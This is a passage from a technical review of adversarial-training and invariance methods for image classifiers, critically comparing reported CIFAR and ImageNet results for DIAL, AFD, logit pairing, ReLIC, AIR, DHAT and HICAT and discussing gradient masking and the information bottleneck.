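### DIAL's results on CIFAR-10

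Levi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 for 100 epochs against ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. They report averages of three runs, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. The last two rows of this table add adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
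| Standard adversarial training | 85.10% | 56.28% | 51.52% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.60% | 53.08% |
| DIAL-CE | 89.59% | 54.31% | 49.85% |
| DIAL-KL | 85.25% | 58.43% | 53.75% |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.36% | 59.27% | 56.17% |
| DIAL with AWP | 85.91% | 61.10% | 56.78% |

DIAL-KL beats TRADES by 1.8 points under PGD but only 0.7 under AutoAttack. With AWP, the gain shrinks similarly, from 1.8 to 0.6. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore comes from evaluating with PGD. The remaining gain is larger than the variation between seeds, but ordinary changes to training settings can produce gains as large. AWP adds 3.1 points to TRADES under AutoAttack, over four times as much as the domain head.

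The TRADES baseline may have used different training settings from Levi and colleagues' model. Its clean and PGD accuracies are within 0.01 points of those in the original TRADES paper. If Levi and colleagues reused the original network instead of training a new one, differences in weight decay or training schedule could explain some of the 0.7-point gap.

The results on other datasets are more encouraging. With a small residual network, DIAL-KL has higher accuracy than TRADES under AutoAttack, by 1.5 points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.95 points on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher on both. The improvement is small, but it is probably real because it recurs on three datasets without lowering clean accuracy.

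DIAL-CE makes a different trade-off, gaining 4.5 points of clean accuracy over standard adversarial training and losing 1.7 points under AutoAttack. According to the paper, removing the domain head from DIAL-CE leaves standard adversarial training, but the loss would still include clean images. The ablation implies that this version has 87.8% accuracy on clean images and 51.8% under PGD-20. So more than half of the gain in clean accuracy comes from adding clean images to the loss, and the domain head contributes the other 1.8 points, along with 2.5 points under PGD-20. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the domain head helps, but the ablation has no AutoAttack results.

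### Unseen attacks and corruptions

Levi and colleagues also tested attacks that limit the total change to an image rather than the change per pixel. DIAL-CE did best on all of them. For example, under a PGD attack that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, its accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 76.8% for standard adversarial training. Levi and colleagues take these results as evidence of wider robustness.

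But DIAL-CE starts from a higher clean accuracy and loses 9.1 points under this attack, slightly more than the 8.3 points that standard adversarial training loses. DIAL-KL, whose clean accuracy is close to the baseline's, is less accurate than standard adversarial training on all four PGD tests of this type. Neither result suggests that matching features makes a network less sensitive to unfamiliar perturbations.

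The corruption results have the same explanation. Averaged over 18 corruptions such as blur, snow and noise, DIAL has 81.2% accuracy and standard adversarial training has 76.8%. The paper doesn't specify which DIAL variant was tested, but it is almost certainly DIAL-CE, because its 87.1% accuracy on brightened images is higher than DIAL-KL's accuracy on clean ones. Its 4.4-point lead on corrupted images is practically equal to its 4.5-point lead on clean ones.

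Fog and low contrast are still the hardest corruptions, at 66.1% and 48.8%. DIAL leads by 5.9 and 5.5 points on these, about a point more than on clean images, so it may help a little with these changes of style.

### Matching with and without labels

Two related methods use class labels in their matching. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the older one, ATDA, for networks trained with one-step attacks, which take little compute. Its loss penalises differences between the means and covariances of the clean and attacked logits, without using a discriminator. Both penalties are zero in the swapped example. Song and colleagues recognised that even perfect matching does not guarantee that images with the same label end up close together, so they added a term that pulls every image, clean or attacked, towards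 the centre of its class.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, ATDA raised accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 58.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. A version trained against PGD raised accuracy under PGD from 53.0% to 60.2% without lowering clean accuracy. These gains are large, but the networks were small and the tests came before AutoAttack. When Levi and colleagues ran ATDA at the usual budget, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.1%, 11 points below standard adversarial training. Some of that difference may come from using ATDA outside the setting it was tuned for.

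Adversarial Feature Desensitization (AFD) is a purer test of matching. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, give the discriminator the class label and apply the label loss to clean images only. Attacked images affect the extractor only through the discriminator, so any robustness has to come from class-conditional matching. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with the better of two AFD variants:

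| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.89% | 0.55% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 36.14% |
| TRADES | 81.94% | 53.3% | 43.48% |
| AFD | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% |

AFD raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37% without training the label head on any attacked images, so class-conditional matching produces real robustness. AFD compares much less favourably with other methods. It leads TRADES by six points under PGD but trails it by six under AutoAttack. It is level with standard adversarial training, but that baseline is weak: its accuracy under PGD is more than nine points below the *PRBench* figure.

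Bashivan and colleagues expected AFD to hold up better against stronger attacks than standard adversarial training. Standard adversarial training uses an imperfect attack, so it minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case error, while AFD, they argue, minimises an upper bound. But AFD's discriminator learns from examples produced by the same kind of imperfect attack, and the bound covers only the error on those examples. A stronger attack produces a different distribution, to which the bound doesn't apply. The 22-point drop from PGD to AutoAttack fits this explanation.

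"Adversarial Feature Desensitization" also tested pairwise matching on MNIST, penalizing the distance between each image's clean and attacked features. This reached only about 80% robust accuracy, compared with 97% for AFD under PGD. If PGD overstates AFD's robustness on MNIST as well, the true difference is smaller.

### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known failure of an alignment penalty involved pairwise matching, so the swapped example can't explain it. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reasoned that adversarial training assigns an image and its attacked copy to the same class but contains no information that the two are more alike than any other two members of that class. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds this information through a penalty on the squared distance between their logits:

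$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| Z(x_i) - Z(x_i') \big\|^2 ,$$

where $J$ is the adversarial training loss on a mix of clean and attacked images and $m$ is the number of pairs in the batch.

The team tested ALP on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, using targeted attacks, which try to make the model predict a particular wrong class. They reported 27.9% robust accuracy, compared with 3.9% for their adversarial training without pairing and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Their attacks used at most ten steps.

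Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the team's own evaluation code was enough to lower accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, these were the results:

| Evaluation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
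| Claimed by Kannan and colleagues, targeted attack | 27.9% |
| Found by Engstrom and colleagues, targeted attack | 0.6% |
| Found by Engstrom and colleagues, any wrong class | 0.1% |

The targeted attack produced the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The re-evaluation therefore doesn't strictly refute the published 27.9%, but it leaves little reason to believe it.

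Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, went further by training matched networks with and without pairing. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the dataset, they compared a weak ten-step attack with a strong one that used 400 steps and 100 random starts:

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP model released by Kannan's team | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
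| Clean and attacked images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Clean and attacked images, with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Attacked images only, with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released model ranks first under the weak attack and last under the strong one. In the matched comparisons, when training mixes clean and attacked images, pairing improves robustness by 4.1 points here, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on MNIST. When training uses only attacked images, the changes are +0.2, −0.3 and −2.3 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the small differences are unreliable. Still, the pattern suggests that pairing mostly recovers robustness lost by adding clean images to training. The domain head in DIAL-CE, which also trains on a mix, may work the same way.

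### How an alignment penalty can mislead its own attack

An alignment penalty can reward gradient masking, because the network can lower the penalty by making PGD stop somewhere harmless.

Suppose an attacker can shift one pixel by anything from −1 to 1. The correct class leads by 2 on the clean image, and its lead falls slowly to 1.9 as the shift goes to −1. In the other direction the lead first rises, but at a shift of 0.6 it dips narrowly to −1, and the network gives the wrong label. PGD follows the slope from the clean image to a shift of −1, where the label is still correct. The squared difference between the leads on the clean and attacked images is only 0.01 there, so the two images look almost perfectly aligned, but at the dip it would be 9. An attack with many random starts would eventually start close enough to the dip to find it.

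Plots of the loss around test images suggest that something similar happens with logit pairing. Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial logit pairing (ALP) sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image. Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima where an attack gets stuck.

Clean logit pairing, also proposed by Kannan, penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images. The two images usually come from different classes, so there is no reason to expect the penalty to align a clean image with its attacked copy. On MNIST, a network trained this way nevertheless had 62.4% accuracy under the default PGD attack, though more steps, larger steps and 10,000 random starts reduced this to 4.1%. A penalty on logits can evidently make a network appear robust without aligning clean images with their attacked copies.

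TRADES also uses pairwise matching and loses only a few points under AutoAttack, so the problem isn't inherent in pairing. The choice of inner attack may matter. TRADES uses perturbations that maximize its penalty, whereas ALP uses perturbations targeted at a chosen wrong class and then penalizes the resulting distance between logits.

For any alignment method, the evaluator should therefore increase the number of attack steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling. An attack that estimates gradients from random changes to the image is not a safe substitute. Mosbach and colleagues tried one such attack, SPSA, with a single start on the clean-pairing network, and it left accuracy at 44.8%.

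## Penalties on dependence on style and background

An attacked image has the same lighting and background as its original, so matching the two doesn't train a network to ignore either. A style-invariance penalty targets style directly by simulating a change of style. The training program edits each image in two ways that should leave its label unchanged, such as cropping it and shifting its colours, and penalises the network if its output differs between the two versions:

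$$\min_\theta \; L + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'}\, d\big(q_\theta(\cdot \mid a(x)),\, q_\theta(\cdot \mid a'(x))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the main training loss, $a$ and $a'$ are random edits called augmentations, $q_\theta$ is the network's output probabilities, and $d$ is a distance such as the KL divergence. Some later methods use the same idea but treat the image's background as its style.

### ReLIC

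Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) gave this penalty a causal interpretation in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*. Their method, ReLIC, learns a representation from unlabelled images, and a classifier can later be trained on top of it. ReLIC uses the graph later used in CausalAdv, in which content and style are independent, and treats each augmentation as an intervention on style, $do(S=s)$.

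Without class labels, every training image serves as its own class. The network receives an augmented copy of image $x_i$ and has to pick out another augmented copy of the same image from a set of candidates. Write $a$ for the pair of augmentations, $\phi_a(x_i, x_j)$ for the similarity of the two representations and $\tau$ for a constant that sets how sharply the network chooses. The probability of candidate $x_j$ is

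$$p^{do(a)}(j \mid x_i) \propto \exp\big(\phi_a(x_i, x_j)/\tau\big),$$

and the loss for one image is

$$-\log p^{do(a)}(i \mid x_i) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{do(a)}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p^{do(a')}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big).$$

The first term is the contrastive loss, which many other methods use by itself, and the second is the invariance penalty. Suppose the network gives the correct photograph, of a dog, a probability of 0.7, another dog 0.2 and a giraffe 0.1. Under a second pair of augmentations, the other dog and the giraffe swap probabilities. The contrastive loss is the same both times because it depends only on the correct photograph's probability, but the penalty is about 0.07. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) describes the penalty as keeping an image's similarities to all the candidates constant across augmentations.

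Mitrovic's team proved that this invariance carries over from recognising individual images to recognising classes. The probability of "dog" is a sum over individual dogs, so if style affects none of the terms, it can't affect the sum. The theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a network that gives the same output for every image is also invariant, and the contrastive loss has to rule that network out. The theorem also doesn't cover the perturbation $E$, since it concerns only interventions on style.

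The team tested ReLIC on corrupted ImageNet images and on ImageNet-R, a set of other renditions of the same classes, but not on adversarial attacks. In both columns, lower is better:

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Corruption error score | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 76.7 | 63.9% |
| SimCLR (contrastive loss only) | 87.5 | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 76.4 | 77.4% |
| BYOL | 72.3 | 77.0% |
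| ReLIC with BYOL's set-up | 70.8 | 76.2% |

The penalty improves a lot on SimCLR but only a little on BYOL, whose loss already pulls the representations of two augmented copies together. On renditions, every network trained without labels is at least 12 points worse than the one trained with them. Labels probably help for several reasons, but the penalty also doesn't cover the change in style from photograph to drawing, because blurring, cropping and recolouring a photograph don't produce a drawing.

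Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the choice of augmentations implicitly defines what counts as style. If the augmentations include conversion to greyscale, colour counts as style, even for a classifier that has to tell lemons from limes. A tight crop can also remove the object, which changes the content.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) also criticizes ReLIC for assuming that content and style are independent, and for not addressing identifiability, which is whether the data determine the split between the two. The paper's own model allows content to influence style, as when a photo of a cow is more likely to have a grass background.

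### Adversarial Invariant Regularization

*Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the penalty to attacked images. It builds on adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), which trains a robust representation without labels. ACL uses PGD to perturb each of two augmented copies of an image so that the copies are hard to match, then trains the network on both the clean and the attacked copies.

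Their graph adds the attack to ReLIC's. The image $x$ and the weights $\theta$ determine the attacked image $\tilde x$, and both images predict the proxy label $y^R$, the identity of the original image. The team writes the path through the attack as

$$p(y^R \mid x) = p(y^R \mid \tilde x)\, p(\tilde x \mid x)$$

and requires the right-hand side to stay the same under every augmentation. This step is loose. The exact rule sums over all possible attacked images, and if PGD always returned the same one, the second factor would simply be 1.

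In practice, Xu's team estimates both factors from similarities within a batch $B$. Let $f$ be the network's output, $x^u$ the copy of $x$ under augmentation $u$, $\tilde x^u$ its attacked version, and $t$ a constant like $\tau$ above. Then

$$q_u(x) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\, f(\tilde x^u))/t}}{\sum_{x_k \in B} e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(x_k),\, f(\tilde x_k^u))/t}}, \qquad r_u(x) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde x^u),\, f(x^u))/t}}{\sum_{x_k \in B} e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde x_k^u),\, f(x_k^u))/t}},$$

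and the adversarial penalty for augmentations $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \sum_{x \in B} q_i(x)\, r_i(x) \log \frac{q_i(x)\, r_i(x)}{q_j(x)\, r_j(x)} .$$

The standard penalty $\mathcal{L}_{std}$ is the same expression with a budget of zero, so the attacked copy equals the augmented one and only the similarity between $x$ and $x^u$ remains. The full loss is $\ell_{ACL} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{std} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{adv}$, with both weights set to 0.5.

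These formulas give a weaker penalty than ReLIC's. ReLIC compares one image with all the candidates, while these formulas compare each image only with its own copies and sum those similarities over the batch in the denominator. Suppose a batch has two images, and each has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy under a crop but only 0.3 under a colour change. Each image's share is one half under both augmentations, so the standard penalty is zero even though the colour change altered both representations. The contrastive loss still penalises the low similarity, which partly makes up for the weaker penalty.

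The adversarial penalty can also be negative, because the products $q_u r_u$ needn't sum to one. In a batch of two, let $q_i$ be (0.8, 0.2) and $r_i$ be (0.2, 0.8), and let every share under $j$ be 0.5. The penalty is then about −0.14, which is lower than the zero it would be if the two augmentations agreed perfectly. Minimising it therefore doesn't strictly enforce invariance. This seems to do little harm in practice, since a version that uses the sum of two proper KL divergences scored within 0.3 points of the original under AutoAttack.

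### What the penalty adds under AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs with a budget of 8/255, then fine-tuned it with labels in several ways. One way freezes the representation and trains a linear classifier on clean images. Another continues training the whole network on attacked images. They applied the penalties to ACL and to DynACL, a stronger variant. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without and with the penalties was:

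| Method and fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, linear classifier | 78.27% → 80.03% | 37.39% → 38.89% |
| DynACL, linear classifier | 75.39% → 78.08% | 45.05% → 45.17% |
| ACL, whole network | 82.14% → 82.42% | 49.42% → 49.84% |
| DynACL, whole network | 81.86% → 82.14% | 50.52% → 50.60% |

The gain in clean accuracy with a linear classifier is solid. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changes in three of the four rows. It improves more on the other datasets after whole-network fine-tuning, by 0.6 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.5 points for DynACL on STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs. The published standard deviations are mostly around 0.1 points, but they come from repeating only the fine-tuning. The team trained its own representations and downloaded most of the baselines, so differences between pre-training runs could account for some of the smaller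 gains.

The measured benefit of the penalties also depends on the fine-tuning settings. The team pre-trained DynACL on CIFAR-10, transferred it to STL-10, and later repeated the fine-tuning with a tool that chooses the settings automatically. The penalties' gain under AutoAttack fell from 2.1 points to 0.3 with a linear classifier trained on attacked images, and from 1.4 to 0.1 with one trained on clean images. Most of the original gain in this transfer evidently came from settings that suited the baseline badly. For the transfer from CIFAR-100 to STL-10, the gain was below 0.4 points under either procedure.

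An ablation with ACL and a linear classifier tests each penalty alone. The standard penalty, at weight 0.5, raises AutoAttack accuracy by 0.1 points, so invariance to augmentation on clean images adds almost no robustness here. The adversarial penalty raises accuracy by 1.3 points. However, it also contains similarities between clean and attacked images, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gain comes from removing style or from matching those images, as the methods in the previous section do.

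DynACL fits the style account poorly. It starts with strong augmentations and weakens them during training, which in causal terms means smaller interventions on style. Yet with a linear classifier it is 7.7 points more robust than ACL, about five times the gain from adding the penalties to ACL. DynACL also shifts weight towards the loss on attacked images during training, so weaker augmentation may not explain the whole gain.

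On corrupted CIFAR-10 images at the highest severity, the penalties raise ACL's accuracy with a linear classifier from 62.8% to 64.3%, slightly less than they raise its clean accuracy. The result for DynACL with whole-network fine-tuning is more encouraging, because accuracy on corrupted images rises from 65.6% to 66.8% while clean accuracy rises by only 0.3 points. Fog and low contrast remain the worst cases, at 28.7% and 19.0% with the penalties, even though contrastive methods usually use random colour changes as augmentations. The network seems to become invariant mainly to the range of changes used in training.

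Fine-tuning the whole network on attacked images is supervised adversarial training from a better starting point. None of these comparisons includes supervised adversarial training without the pre-training, so they don't show how much the pre-training adds. In other papers, small residual networks trained from scratch reach about 47% to 48% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.5% for DynACL without the penalties and 50.6% with them. Pre-training may therefore add two or three points, and the style penalties about a tenth of a point. The approach is more useful when labels are scarce. With labels for 1% of the training images, DynACL reached 45.8% without the penalties and 46.3% with them.

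### Inverse adversarial examples and the background

Augmentations leave the background mostly in place, although it is the textbook example of style. DHAT and its successor HICAT try to remove its influence from a particular kind of adversarial training that uses inverse adversarial examples. An ordinary attack raises the loss, and an inverse attack lowers it within the same kind of budget:

$$\check x = x + \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

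An inverse example looks like the original image but makes the network more confident in the correct class. UIAT, an earlier method, trains the network so that its prediction on an attacked image matches its prediction on the inverse example. This addresses a weakness of TRADES, which matches the attacked prediction to the prediction on the clean image even when that prediction is wrong.

The DHAT paper, *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024), reports that inverse attacks shift UIAT's attention towards the background. The researchers used heat maps to mark the image regions that contributed most to the predicted class, then measured how much these regions overlapped with the true object and the true background. The overlap with the background grew with the strength of the inverse attack, and grew faster for UIAT than for standard adversarial training.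 Heat maps are only a rough guide to what a network uses, but the result is plausible because a perturbation that may change every pixel can strengthen background features as easily as those of the object.

DHAT corrects the target by removing the background's contribution. It blanks out the object in the inverse example, computes the logits $\check z_B$ of what remains, and subtracts them from the logits $\check z$ of the full inverse example. The attacked image's logits then have to match $\check z - \check z_B$. This assumes that a network's logits are roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, which is a strong assumption for a deep network, especially since an image with its object blanked out is an unusual input.

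### HICAT's estimator and losses

Subtracting the whole background can discard useful evidence. The test on ImageNet photographs with their backgrounds removed, in which many classes lost accuracy and others didn't, led Luo and colleagues to make the subtraction depend on the image. HICAT first estimates whether the background helps. A separate classifier computes the probability $p$ of the correct class for the full image and the probability $p'$ for a copy in which noise covers the object. The score is

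$$b(x) = \frac{[p - p']_+ - [p' - p]_+}{[p - p']_+ + [p' - p]_+ + \xi},$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\xi$ prevents division by zero. A small network $g$ learns to predict this score from the image alone, and HICAT freezes it before adversarial training begins. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the background helps, and a score near −1 that it misleads. The corrected target is

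$$\check z^* = \check z - w(x)\,\check z_B, \qquad w(x) = \frac{1 - g(x)}{2},$$

so HICAT keeps a helpful background and subtracts a misleading one.

The score doesn't measure this well. Only one of the two brackets can be positive, so for small $\xi$ the score is almost exactly 1 or −1. For example, with $\xi = 0.01$ and $p = 0.95$ on the full image, the score is 0.97 if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 60% from the background alone, and 0.99 if it gives 5%. A background that strongly suggests the class therefore gets nearly the same score as one that carries no information about it, and both count as "helpful". The score turns negative only if covering the object makes the classifier more confident, which should be uncommon. If so, HICAT subtracts very little from most images.

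Two losses then join the ordinary adversarial training loss. The first is the KL divergence between the corrected target and the prediction on the attacked image. The second, also part of DHAT in a simpler form, pushes the full logits away from the background logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = -\big(1 - |g(x)|\big)\,\big\|\check z - \mathrm{Proj}_{\check z_B}(\check z)\big\|_p .$$

The projection is the part of $\check z$ in the direction of $\check z_B$, and the loss rewards a large remainder. For example, if $\check z = (3, 4)$ and $\check z_B = (1, 0)$, the remainder is $(0, 4)$, with length 4. Doubling $\check z$ doubles that length to 8 without changing the angle between $\check z$ and the background logits. Luo and colleagues say that the geometric argument holds when the overall size of the logits is controlled, but the formula doesn't control it. The loss may therefore partly reward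 larger logits. Larger logits weaken PGD on cross-entropy, which makes AutoAttack the more informative test.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Luo and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with each method under the same schedule. The budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet-1K. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
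|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.67% / 51.90% | 57.94% / 28.90% | 64.25% / 40.02% |
| UIAT | 82.94% / 52.17% | 57.65% / 29.03% | 62.64% / 40.18% |
| DHAT | 83.95% / 53.10% | 59.14% / 30.17% | 65.90% / 41.70% |
| HICAT | 85.92% / 54.56% | 62.38% / 31.24% | 67.12% / 42.85% |

DHAT beats UIAT by 0.9 to 1.5 points under AutoAttack, and HICAT adds another 1.1 to 1.5. Clean accuracy rises too, so neither method is just trading clean accuracy for robustness, as tuning TRADES does. Both produce ordinary classifiers at test time, which makes AutoAttack results reasonably trustworthy here. PGD results are less trustworthy, since HICAT's lead over AWP on CIFAR-10 is 4.0 points under 50-step PGD but 2.7 under AutoAttack.

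The accuracy tables have no row for standard adversarial training or TRADES. The closest thing to a matched baseline is the first row of an ablation on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, which uses only the ordinary adversarial training loss. In the rows with a "fixed" score, $g(x)$ is zero for every image, so HICAT always subtracts half the background logits.

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
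| Adversarial training loss alone | 78.10% | 48.21% |
| With matching to the target, fixed score | 78.85% | 49.18% |
| With matching to the target, learned score | 79.03% | 49.81% |
| With orthogonality loss, fixed score | 78.51% | 49.05% |
| With orthogonality loss, learned score | 78.96% | 49.66% |
| With both losses, learned score | 79.28% | 50.25% |

The full method gains 2.0 points over its own baseline, and the learned score accounts for about 0.6 points in each pairing. The ablation also seems to include a run with the learned score but neither loss. The score affects training only through those two losses, so that run should match the baseline, but its AutoAttack accuracy is 0.5 points higher. If this is ordinary variation between runs, the 0.6-point gain from the learned score is hard to distinguish from noise.

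On the larger WideResNet, the learned score looks more useful. With both losses and the fixed score, which subtracts half of the background logits, accuracy under AutoAttack is 52.99%. A separate score for each class raises it to 53.73%, and a score for each image raises it to 54.56%. DHAT subtracts all of the background logits and reaches 53.10%, so subtracting half is no better. This is puzzling, because halving the removal should have helped if removing too much background were DHAT's main problem.

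HICAT seems more stable than UIAT when the budget for inverse examples rises. At 16/255, UIAT's accuracy falls to about 40.5%, while HICAT's stays above 52%. Luo and colleagues' explanation, that the estimator detects the stronger background bias and suppresses more of it, can't be right as it stands. The estimator is frozen and its input is the clean image, so its score is the same at every budget.

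HICAT's advantage is smaller against results reported in other papers. On a WideResNet-34-10, HICAT has 56.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.90% for AWP. But Levi and colleagues reported 56.17% for TRADES with AWP on the same architecture. HICAT is only 0.03 points more accurate than that baseline under AutoAttack, though it is still 2.1 points more accurate on clean images.

The comparison with large amounts of generated data has a bigger problem, because the baseline figures may be too low. Luo and colleagues report that HICAT with 200,000 generated images practically matches an earlier method that used 100 million, with 61.3% against 61.4% on one network and 62.2% for both on a larger one. But RobustBench lists 63.4% and 66.1% for what appear to be the same two earlier networks, which would put HICAT about two and four points behind. That is still a good result for one five-hundredth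 of the images.

HICAT's robust generalisation gap on CIFAR-10, the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images, is 2.9 points, compared with 3.51 for DHAT. The two figures may not be comparable. Luo and colleagues say they measure the gap with ten-step PGD, but DHAT's 3.51 points equal the difference between 56.61% and 53.10% in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, and 53.10% is DHAT's accuracy under AutoAttack.

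### Which background, and whose masks

HICAT needs a mask that separates object from background, and by default the mask comes from the heat map of another robust network. The mask therefore counts any part of the image that this network doesn't use as background. If the network has learned to recognise cows by the grass, the mask will include the grass in the object, and HICAT will preserve this shortcut instead of removing it.

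Replacing the heat maps with better masks from SAM, a general segmentation model, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.56% to 56.10% and clean accuracy by 1.5 points. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the location of the background matters. It also means that HICAT benefits from models trained on other data, an advantage the baselines don't have. A run with random masks of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on finding the background.

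The case for keeping some backgrounds is stronger than the case for HICAT's particular estimator. On an example image of a snowplough, DHAT's confidence in the correct class is 70.4% and HICAT's is 90.4%, presumably because snow is good evidence for a snowplough. HICAT's clean accuracy is also higher than DHAT's on all three datasets, by 1.2 to 3.2 points. However, the class-by-class ImageNet test is noisy because it has only 50 images per class. If removing the background changed the outcome for a fifth of them, the standard error of the accuracy change would be about six points. With that much noise, a ranking of 1,000 classes would show large differences even if there were none, so the gains some classes seem to make when their background is removed may be partly due to chance.

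Whether background should influence predictions depends on where people will use the classifier. Snow helps identify a snowplough if new photographs come from the same kind of collection as the training set, but relying on snow can cause errors when the snowplough is parked in a garage in July. AutoAttack can't show how much the classifier relies on the background because it leaves the background essentially in place. A test that swaps backgrounds between classes would measure this reliance directly.

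Ignoring the background could improve robustness simply by reducing the number of pixels the network uses, regardless of their causal role. In the linear example from the beginning, an attacker's small changes add up over all the pixel values. If the network ignores half the image, the attack has half the effect, provided the remaining weights don't grow to compensate. A random mask might improve robustness in a similar way.

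### Style randomisation without attacks

A network can also train on images with randomised style and no attacks. The best-known dataset of this kind is Stylized-ImageNet, by Geirhos and colleagues. Its retextured photographs produced the six-point gain on corruptions mentioned earlier.

*Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (Fu, Dong and Meng, 2025) illustrates both the problem of dependence on style and the difficulty of solving it with a penalty. Fu, Dong and Meng trained a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, on ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Its performance on ordinary photographs improved throughout training, but its performance on restyled versions of the same photographs peaked partway through and then declined. This suggests that the network was coming to depend more on texture.

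Adding restyled images to the training set didn't fix this. When the network had to reconstruct the restyled image, it learned to copy textures. A gentler method, which alters the image's frequencies and has the network reconstruct the original, only matched the ordinary network. The paper's own method, HyGDL, trains the network to give an image and its restyled copy the same representation. It averages the two representations to get a content direction and defines style as whatever is orthogonal to it, so the separation of content from style is partly a matter of definition, as in CausalAdv.

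There is little reason to expect these penalties to provide robustness to attacks. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each of the 3,072 pixel values moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the output of a linear unit with weights of similar size typically shifts by about 1.7 times the average weight, because the typical size of a sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number. The attacker in the earlier example, who chooses the direction of every change, shifts the output by 96 times the average weight, which is about 55 times as much. Restyling changes an image by far more than 8/255, but in directions the attacker doesn't need to use.

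In the comparison by Ness and colleagues, CaaM collapsed under attack, which is consistent with this because CaaM also trains without attacks. As in the two-pixel example, a network can be insensitive to every change of style in its training set and still fail when an attacker changes a few pixel values slightly.

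## Information bottlenecks with a causal penalty

The penalties on style and background require someone to choose the edits or mark the background. An information bottleneck needs neither, and instead trains the network to discard everything in an image that doesn't help predict the label. There is much to discard, since an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits and its label at most 3.3. CausalIB, the method from Hua and colleagues, adds a causal penalty to this compression.

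### The bottleneck and its variational loss

Mutual information, written $I(Z;Y)$, measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. It is zero if the two are independent. For an image $X$, its label $Y$ and a representation $Z$ that the network computes from $X$, the bottleneck objective is

$$\min\; -I(Z;Y) + \alpha\, I(Z;X).$$

The first term rewards information about the label, and the weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each bit that the representation keeps about the image.

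Both quantities depend on the unknown distribution of images, so nobody can compute them exactly for a deep network. Alemi and colleagues replaced them with bounds in 2017, which gave the variational information bottleneck (VIB). Its encoder turns an image into a Gaussian distribution $p(z \mid x)$, with a mean and a standard deviation for each feature. The network draws a random $z$ from this distribution and predicts label probabilities $q(y \mid z)$. The loss is

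$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big),$$

where $r(z)$ is a fixed standard normal distribution.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the noise. Up to a constant, it is an upper bound on $-I(Z;Y)$, because $q$ can't predict labels better on average than the true probabilities $p(y \mid z)$ would. The second term is an upper bound on $I(Z;X)$, which is the average KL divergence of $p(z \mid x)$ from the true overall distribution of $z$. Replacing that distribution with any other, including $r$, can't lower the average. A low loss therefore guarantees a low value of the original objective.

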